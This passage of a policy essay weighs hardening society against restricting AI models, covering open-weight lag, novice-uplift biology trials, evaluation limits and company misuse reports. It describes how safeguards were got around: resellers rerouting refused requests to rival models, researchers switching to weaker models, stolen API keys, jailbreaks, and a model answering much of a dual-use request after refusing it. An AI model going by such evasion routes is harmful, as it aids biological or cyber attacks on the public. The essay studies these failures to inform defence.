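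Buterin, one of the leading advocates of hardening, found the most compelling criticism of defensive acceleration to be that human-level AI might be only three years away, too soon for better defenses to be ready. In that case, Buterin would support liability rules and, if those weren't enough, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. That emergency measure would be far more restrictive than a chatbot's refusals.

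Jackson also deliberately sets aside the most extreme scenarios and concentrates on incidents that cost from millions to billions of dollars. Some of these would pass OpenAI's $1 billion threshold for catastrophe, but none resembles a pandemic that kills millions. Jackson still thinks resilience would be critical early in an AI-enabled pandemic, before other responses were ready, and says explicitly that the case for resilience is not a case against prevention.

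### Worms, fuzzers and encryption

Kapoor and Narayanan draw their historical evidence mainly from computing. Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, caused billions of dollars in damage. They say companies successfully countered worms by paying people who reported flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically, and getting better at distributing fixes, rather than by restricting access to computers.

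Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. They have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan say fuzzers nevertheless became mainly defensive tools, because defenders had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did and organizations that work on cyberdefense paid for much of the development.

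The American government did try to restrict encryption. It controlled exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

The worms are good evidence that society can adapt to a new kind of attack, but adapting was painful. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government help with security might have reduced the harm. Society could also learn from each worm because it survived them all, but it would suffer much more harm if it had to learn from a series of deliberate pandemics.

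The comparison with fuzzers is weaker now that a model like Astra can both find a flaw and work out how to exploit it. Rescorla, who also favors downstream defenses, thinks that AI currently gives attackers the advantage in cybersecurity and may do so for some time. Attackers have similar tools to defenders and can use a flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

Encryption is itself a defense, so restricting it made people less safe. Restricting a model that helps engineers find flaws may do the same, but restricting instructions for making a virus more dangerous hardly would. The encryption case also shows that restrictions don't always escalate as Kapoor and Narayanan predict, because those restrictions were loosened. Similarly, a bill that followed the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995 would at first have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online, but the law that passed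 covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. For lasting escalation, Kapoor and Narayanan cite an older example, in which terrorist attacks with dynamite led to more surveillance by the FBI.

### What is known about whether it works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. Two supporters of resilience worked on the report, Kapoor as a member of the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The report lists many possible measures, such as segmenting computer networks, stockpiling medicines, and restoring systems from offline backups, but its examples come from dangers that didn't involve AI.

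The relevance of a defense's past record to AI-enabled attacks depends on whether the defense works regardless of an attack's source. If a backup works equally well whoever destroyed the original files, decades of experience with ordinary ransomware are evidence of how well backups would work against AI-enabled attacks. Bengio and colleagues cite research on disasters, health and other fields that suggests resilience measures can reduce failures and improve recovery. Past experience provides weaker evidence about attacks that are much faster or more numerous than before, and little evidence about measures that few people have tried at scale.

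Defenses can also fail because they depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Bengio and colleagues also warn that AI tools built for defense can help attackers, and cite a study suggesting that biology already favors offense.

One proposed explanation for the slow progress is that the benefits of resilience are spread across society, so no single company or agency gains enough to pay for it, and AI developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems. By comparison, the companies behind Stargate, a single data center project, have pledged $500 billion over four years.

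### Why governments have done so little

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have a poor record on resilience, which they blame on the number of people who have to cooperate. A government has to pass laws, find money, coordinate its agencies, build early warning systems, and get information to hospitals, utilities and others that can use it. In the United States, decades of added procedures and chances to veto decisions have made this difficult. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, since a president can sometimes do it alone, and it feels fair because the burden falls on those who created the risk. Even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and protection for safety researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action.

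This is a serious problem for their strategy, because a defense helps only where somebody installs it. Suppose cleaner air halved infections in any building that had it. If a fifth of buildings installed it, and infections were otherwise spread evenly, total infections would fall by only about 10%, not counting any later infections this prevented. Comparing an ideal version of hardening with blocking as companies practice it now would be unfair.

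But the objection also applies to strict nonproliferation, which governments would need a great deal of skill and international cooperation to enforce. Some hardening needs no new law. Jackson lists steps that individuals, companies and local emergency services can take, such as keeping a way to operate essential systems without AI. A water company that does this protects its customers even if Congress does nothing. The steps that need collective action, including those that address the weakest-link problem, still depend on governments that have so far done little.

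Society has done little hardening so far, which is a good reason not to give up blocking in the expectation that hardening will soon replace it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, likewise argues that preparing society should reinforce efforts to govern advanced AI, not replace them. The lack of action is a much weaker reason to spend less on hardening, since little has been done partly because so few people have funded it. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if policymakers don't invest heavily in resilience, events will force them to adopt restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

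## The case for using restrictions to buy time for defenses

A company can restrict a model within days, but the restriction does little good once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Hardening can take years, but a hospital that has built offline backups keeps them whichever models come out next. The main compromise between the two strategies is for developers to hold back a dangerous capability for a while so that everybody else can use the delay to prepare.

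Helen Toner set out this position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts most of the argument for nonproliferation, agreeing that capable models could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, that society can't reliably stop them, and that one success could be catastrophic. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

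### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training the best model costs more and more, while the cost of reproducing any level of performance already reached falls quickly. Toner therefore separates two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever the most advanced models can do at the time. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, which stays just as dangerous after more advanced models have surpassed it.

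Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model with this ability costs $1 billion to train and that the cost falls by a factor of four each year. After five years, it would be about $1 million. A government that once had to watch a handful of companies would have to watch thousands of organizations. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. In 2025, research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay at a year or less for consumer graphics chips in general.

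Toner expects controls on AI to become both more invasive and less effective over time. Toner illustrates this with a scenario that hasn't happened with nuclear weapons, in which the amount and purity of uranium needed for a small weapon keep dropping. Inspectors could at first watch the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

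Toner's objection to the nonproliferation proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is therefore narrower than it may look. Export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they might limit who can build a frontier-scale cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, and she finds them promising for that purpose.

### Two ways to lengthen the buffer

In Toner's account, the adaptation buffer starts when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model has the capability. It ends when the capability is widely available.

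Developers can give defenders more time by keeping their newest models private and releasing open-weight equivalents only months or years later. Toner favors this kind of limited delay. She also thinks many people who call for nonproliferation want little more than this, since when pressed they often talk about delaying open releases by a year or two.

The other way to gain time is to start earlier, using better forecasts. Toner values AI companies' trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons. In 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Forecasting has the advantage of restricting nobody, but it gains time only if hospitals and governments are willing to spend money on a danger that no model yet poses.

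Toner admits this may not be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could cause huge damage if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, or if the operators of critical infrastructure couldn't change their practices in time. She still thinks using the buffer well is a better bet than trying to prevent access forever.

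OpenAI has adopted a similar idea for cybersecurity. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, calls this period the "defender's window". In *The Defender's Window*, he writes that in 2026 the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies have since released open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier. OpenAI sells the tools that Brockman urges defenders to adopt, though he notes that competitors sell them too.

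In *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, a forum post mostly about biology, Ben_N (2026) asks how little restriction would be enough. Ben_N's "minimum-viable" governance starts with physical chokepoints, such as DNA synthesis and laboratory equipment, because controls there depend much less on how capable or open the models are. It adds technical safeguards and early access for defenders, with broad limits on access as a last resort. Ben_N makes an exception for open-weight releases because they can't be reversed, so waiting for evidence of misuse may leave it too late to act.

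### How long the buffer is now

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives a rough measure of the buffer, because anyone can use a capability once a model that has it is free to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index of AI performance. For each open-weight model, it identified the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored at least as well 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

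However, the buffer lasted only 64 days, from when Fable 5.1 reached that level until Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. Attackers could already download the model during the other 29 days of the three months, so those days gave defenders no extra time before it spread.

In cybersecurity, the gap appears to be longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it with an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That is between the scores of two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The six-to-seven-month gap also includes about a month when GLM-5.3's weights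 were already public, judging from Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, so the buffer itself was probably nearer five or six months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier.

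It isn't clear that the buffer is shrinking in general. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the average lag on Epoch AI's general index had grown slightly, from three months in 2025 to four in 2026. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

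Unreleased models make the true gap longer than any of these figures. Raschka starts counting when a closed model becomes public, but its developer may have had the capability for months by then. The 27 days between OpenAI's warning about Astra and its release gave defenders extra time only because the warning was public. If a company keeps such a capability secret, outsiders can't use the additional time.

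The buffer can also be shorter than the open-weight lag, because thieves might steal a model's weights and a government with its own AI industry need not wait for an open-weight release. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China either already has comparable cyber capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

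Astra was released on September 3, so three to seven months later is early December 2026 to early April 2027. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) suggests what attackers might gain by then. With its cyber safeguards disabled, Astra broke into a simulated network without human help in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

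### What defenders can finish in three to seven months

If a defense takes less time to put in place than the buffer lasts, defenders can wait until the capability appears at the frontier and still finish before it spreads. If it takes longer, they have to start before any model has the capability, by at least the difference between the two times.

The times in this table are invented to show the calculation. They assume that work proceeds at a steady rate.

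| Defense | Time needed | Done after 3 months | Done after 7 months | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, ship and install one urgent software fix | 2 months | 100% | 100% | None |
| Replace hospital equipment that nobody can patch | 18 months | 17% | 39% | 11 to 15 months |
| Put air cleaning in 1,000 buildings, at 20 a month | 50 months | 6% | 14% | 43 to 47 months |

The result for buildings would hold even if the numbers were far off. A city that worked five times as fast would still need ten months, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to get funding. An extra month of delay would let the city in the table finish another 20 buildings, or 2% of the total. For a software company one month from finishing a fix, that extra month could let customers get the fix before attackers get the model.

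Restrictions therefore help most where defenders can act quickly, which favors cybersecurity over biology. This is a problem for the compromise, because the worst attacks people fear are biological. The delay they provide may also be no longer in biology than in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the dual-use biology requests.

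An evaluation detects a capability only once a model has it or nearly has it. That is too late to begin refitting buildings. A city that began refitting 20 a month when Toner published her essay would still be less than halfway through its thousand. It is probably also too late to begin work on several other items on Toner's list, such as a universal flu vaccine, broad-spectrum antivirals and better networks for detecting disease. Hospitals and water companies also need to start replacing old equipment without waiting for a test result. Countries might be able to stockpile masks within a buffer if manufacturers had enough to sell, but not if every country ordered at once.

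Software teams can't start fixing a flaw until someone finds it, so they depend more on the buffer itself. They also have to get each fix to users before the buffer ends. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that were public but hadn't yet shipped in the Firefox browser. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Once attackers have models like this, they can use a published fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

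### Why defenders get access first

Trusted access is meant to let defenders use the buffer to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same model. Suppose a new model can find 100 serious flaws in a widely used program, and the program's developers can repair 15 a month. If attackers get the model on the same day as the developers, they can try to exploit any of the 100 flaws. With six months of exclusive access, the developers can repair 90 of them first, leaving 10.

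The head start helps only if defenders find the flaws that attackers would have found, and if users install the repairs. In one encouraging case, a publicly available OpenAI model found 13 security issues on Brockman's personal website in about 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them. But Brockman could change anything on the site without asking anyone, while a hospital may be unable to switch off a machine that patients need. For such cases, OpenAI's 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, recommends compensating controls, which are other protections for a system that its owner can't patch, such as disconnecting it from the internet. The letter also asks governments to give hospitals and water utilities hands-on support, since a small utility may have nobody who can use a powerful model even if it has permission.

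Early access can also help defenders, as long as they stay ahead. Some people argue that whoever has the best model can always defend against attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this may partly work in some cases, and treats it as one part of using the buffer.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders early access to AI models for software security, and OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense does the same for biology. The case for early access is weaker in biology, because learning how a virus might become more dangerous speeds up a vaccine much less than finding a software flaw speeds up its repair.

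As with Anthropic's exemptions, each trusted user adds a possible leak. Besides stolen accounts, Ben_N mentions dishonest insiders and coercion. A developer that admits only a few large companies reduces this risk but excludes many of the organizations that most need help.

### Temporary controls and wasted time

Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about escalating controls applies even if each restriction is temporary. A new model with new dangers arrives every few months, so the public might always be using something weaker than what companies and governments have. Ben_N worries that society would also have less warning of what is coming if developers kept using a model internally while everyone else saw an older one.

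A government can impose such limits abruptly, as the White House did in June 2026. According to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told White House officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The White House then applied export controls to Fable and its sibling Mythos, covering all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't easily comply, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The restriction on Fable didn't last, since Raschka dates the public release of Fable 5.1 to the start of September. But customers had no published standard for predicting when it would begin or end.

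A developer could answer part of this objection with a rule set in advance, such as a promise to lift a restriction once an open-weight model with the same capability is available. After that, the restriction would mainly burden people who obey it. Ben_N similarly prefers staged release to keeping a model closed permanently. A promise to lift restrictions would be easier to accept for finding software flaws than for designing pathogens, because an open-weight release wouldn't make defenses against pathogens ready.

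Supporters of stricter blocking worry instead that the delay will end before anyone has made good use of it. Toner's plan needs several ambitious projects at once, and governments have been slow to fund even one. If a capability could kill millions and no defense will be ready in seven months, these supporters can reasonably ask for a much longer delay, or for no open-weight release at all. For such cases, the minimum-viable approach relies on physical controls, which could still work after the buffer ends. A California bill, AB 1864, would require companies that make DNA or sell machines for making it to follow federal screening standards. In September, Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for the bill in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

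Others doubt that the delay matters much. In June 2026, Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking capabilities from attackers. That autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. GLM-5.3 had by then roughly matched Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April, and Lambert saw little public evidence of harm.

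A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some called "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert still largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. The disclosures are hard to interpret, because a flaw becomes public both when defenders repair it and when attackers are caught using it. But they do show that much repair work remained after the months when mainly selected defenders had access to Mythos. If attackers had received the same model in April, they would have started with all the flaws still unrepaired in October, plus those that defenders had fixed in between.

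## Do evaluations and refusals stop attackers?

Restricting models gives defenders useful time only if developers restrict the right ones and the restrictions keep attackers from getting help. Supporters of blocking rely on evaluations to identify which models to restrict, and on refusals, classifiers and bans to keep attackers from getting help from them. In 2026, researchers published two substantial studies of how much AI helps novices with biology, and Anthropic described in unusual detail the people it had caught misusing its models.

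### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to learn the main techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet alone. Neither group received teaching or protocols, only a goal for each task and an inventory that included supplies they didn't need.

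The main measure was how many people completed all three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that biologists commonly use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about 2.6.

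AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would appear about 6% of the time. The gap was wider among people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% to 62.5%. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. In an analysis they hadn't planned, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

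The trial was too small for its main result to be strong evidence that AI gives novices little help with viruses. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a doubling, which still matters because doubling an attacker's chance of getting the means would double the expected deaths.

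The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and they didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. Someone working alone would probably do worse with or without AI, but the trial can't show whether AI would help more or less with the steps it left out.

### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over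 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

One of the benchmarks was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, while experts without AI scored 0.222. Scores are low because a typical question requires picking out every true statement from a list, so guessing nearly always fails. The comparison with experts is rough because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

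This study found much more uplift than the laboratory trial. Participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the gap. But this study tested novices on written questions instead of laboratory work. A chatbot can answer a written question in full, and the novice only has to accept the answer. On several of the benchmarks, models alone scored higher than novices using models, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

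The novices had to do the laboratory work by hand, and a model can't keep a dish of cells sterile for them. It can judge whether the cells look healthy only if someone sends it a picture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show careful technique. The models also made mistakes that were hard for a novice to catch. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents, and the AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the internet group did.

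Low completion rates widened the difference between the studies. A moderate benefit is easy to detect across many separate answers, but much harder to detect when success means finishing three difficult tasks and only nine of 153 people did.

Zhang and colleagues found one exception, a long virology design task in which AI access made no real difference. Human participants scored 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it. All of them had received the key scientific paper at the start, so the models may help mainly by saving people the trouble of finding the right document. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

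### When models outscore every expert

Both studies used models from 2025, and models have since improved a great deal on the same kind of test. SecureBio, an independent evaluator that helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, assessed several of OpenAI's models before their release in 2026. In April, it found that GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken the virology test. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model beat every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. In November, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) put the newest model at about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra.

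| Who took the virology test | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% |
| Experts without AI | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 61% |

The conditions were not identical. For example, experts often answered only some of the questions, and the GPT-6.2 Astra score excludes questions the model refused.

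It's hard to say how much the latest scores add to the estimate of danger. The leading model of early 2025 already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, yet people who used models of about that generation in the laboratory trial were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people who didn't. The latest scores don't show whether a model that outperforms every expert would still give novices only modest help in the laboratory or would stop making the mistakes that held them back.

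Developers have nevertheless relied heavily on such tests. In the model cards that Epoch AI reviewed, automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI has since tried to get closer to ordinary laboratory work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, partly because benchmarks based on figures from published papers may leave out the ambiguous images and failed experiments that scientists deal with every day. These tasks should show whether a model can interpret a failed experiment, but they can't show whether a novice could repeat the experiment properly.

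SecureBio's own scientists also talked to the models and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, though it still needed human judgment. GPT-5.5 tended to give general concepts but withhold practical details. They thought this would probably limit how much it helped novices, but that it might still help an experienced person choose a research direction or find out where a project was likely to get stuck. Neither of the two uplift studies could have detected this help to experienced users, because neither gave AI to experts.

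### Why a failed test doesn't show that a model is safe

Although the laboratory trial suggests that a high score can exaggerate the danger, a low score can also understate it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success proves a model can do at least that much, while a failure may only mean that the evaluators used it badly. In one early evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

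For misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of a model than any attacker will, not find the most it could ever do. This is possible in principle if evaluators have a version without refusals and attackers don't, which is why SecureBio asks developers for such versions. The advantage disappears once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Attackers can then keep finding better ways to use the model long after the evaluators have finished. Barnett and Thiergart thought current evaluations were very likely to miss something important even without a leak.

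They also doubt that evaluations can forecast what the next model will be able to do. Many safety frameworks depend on weaker capabilities appearing first, early enough for the developer to prepare. A recent hacking test shows how little warning there may be. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test on the simulated company network that Astra broke into, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI had first given Sol to outside users only ten weeks before it released Astra. A test with partial credit might have shown steadier progress, but somebody watching only for a complete break-in would have had no warning before the capability arrived.

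A successful test puts a lower bound on a model's skill, but not on the harm it would cause. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that risk also depends on how often attackers would use the skill and how much damage it would do. Their main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write convincing emails cheaply and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022. An industry group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names.

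If that attribution is right, the criminals were not limited by their ability to write emails, and a test of how well models write them measured the wrong thing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the tools. That explanation seems more plausible now that attackers use AI for much more than email. But an evaluator still needs to know which step limits attackers to estimate uplift from a test score, and in biology the laboratory trial suggests that the limit often isn't knowledge.

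### Refusals that still help

A safeguard can fail even when the model refuses. In April, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external filters switched off and found that the model sometimes declined a dual-use request, then offered a safer alternative that answered much of the original question. On one planning task, every run contained a refusal, but some of the answers earned points. A company that measures its safeguards only by counting refusals will therefore overestimate how well they work, so someone also has to grade what the model says after it refuses.

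Filters around the model can catch some of what gets through, but how much varies. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested it on prompts that its experts had sorted by risk. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse over 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts, so OpenAI's safeguards were causing very little trouble for legitimate users at that point.

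Outside testing led OpenAI to repair a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing the model on November 17. SecureBio got access on October 26 and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. With the filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in a test on evading the screening of DNA orders, while previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version, which refused every request. With the filters on, the service had blocked every request throughout, so an ordinary user could not have noticed the fault. SecureBio still considered it important because an attacker might get past the filters and a trusted customer might have them switched off.

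This is good evidence that evaluating safeguards can improve them. But a refusal rate of 100% doesn't mean nobody will get past the safeguards, because attackers can try requests that aren't in the benchmark's fixed set. For Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked and used automated attackers to look for new ones. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as high risk. Rechecking old jailbreaks shows that OpenAI has fixed the ones it knows about, but how many others remain depends on how hard and how cleverly people have looked for them.

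Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that 89.6% of their participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards, and they conclude that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use at all. This goes further than the evidence. The Virology Capabilities Test deliberately leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a model that answers its questions may be doing what its developer intended. The figure also comes from what participants happened to write about their work, not from a count of how often the models refused. The study does show that a great deal of useful virology falls outside what safeguards cover.

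The same paper suggests that plausible wrong answers might hinder attackers more than refusals do, because an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a wrong answer wastes time on it. But any filter will sometimes misclassify a vaccine researcher as an attacker, and that researcher would get a wrong answer too.

### The accounts that Anthropic banned

Tests of safeguards use people pretending to be attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) instead studied real attackers, using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to classify against a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

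Two thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Far fewer, 54, had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, but these were on average the most worrying. The researchers gave each account a risk score based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. An attacker's apparent technical ability correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, which fits the fear that AI makes expertise less necessary.

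Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. In addition, the score measures how concerned defenders should be, not whether an attack worked. The sample is a bigger problem for judging safeguards, because it leaves out people who gave up after a few refusals and people Anthropic never caught. Everyone in it had got enough help to leave a detailed record, so refusals plainly hadn't stopped them. We therefore can't use the study to estimate, even roughly, what share of attackers the safeguards stop.

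It does show, as do later cases, that bans often come after the model has done a lot of work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In another theft, the same loose group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic acted after the victims had lost their data.

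Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of a rival copying a model's abilities, and points to their stronger safeguards as a reason. Those safeguards may well be part of the reason, but Anthropic also keeps Mythos from the general public, and it can only report the misuse it detects.

### Five biological cases

The same report describes five cases of biological research that worried Anthropic, and presents them as the first such evidence any company has made public. In all five, working scientists used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm.

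In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have looked for changes that make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that served dozens of life scientists. When Claude refused a request, the reseller sent it to a competitor's model.

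In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used two of the weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

The safeguards did much less in the other three cases. A customer of another reseller had Opus 5, a far more capable model, write an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the research aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two researchers were redesigning toxins and venoms, largely with stated medical goals. One of them told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. The classifiers let nearly all of this work through by design,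 since Anthropic had built them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

The conversations alone could not have shown whether this was medicine or weapons research. Even the scientists might not have known. Anthropic cites the Soviet program Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model can't determine how its answer will be used therefore applies to more of biology than it first appears to. The argument is strong for a professional whose every request could belong to a vaccine project, though it is weak for a novice who asks how to make a known weapon.

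Anthropic concludes that developers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have vetted. That is a reasonable response to uncertainty about intent, and it means developers would decide based on who is asking rather than what they ask. But excluded users can return. In the first case, Anthropic banned the accounts in May and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, yet the operator was back within days. The virus research continued, with Claude helping to edit its results.

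The calculation in which a weak monitor stops more than 99% of long plots depends on the first detection ending the plot. If each ban instead keeps an operator out for three days, and the company manages one ban a month, the operator still has access 90% of the time. Detection is more likely to end the plot of a lone attacker whom the police arrest than that of a foreign institute they can't reach. Supporters of blocking mostly have the lone attacker in mind, but Anthropic's cases are evidence about the institute.

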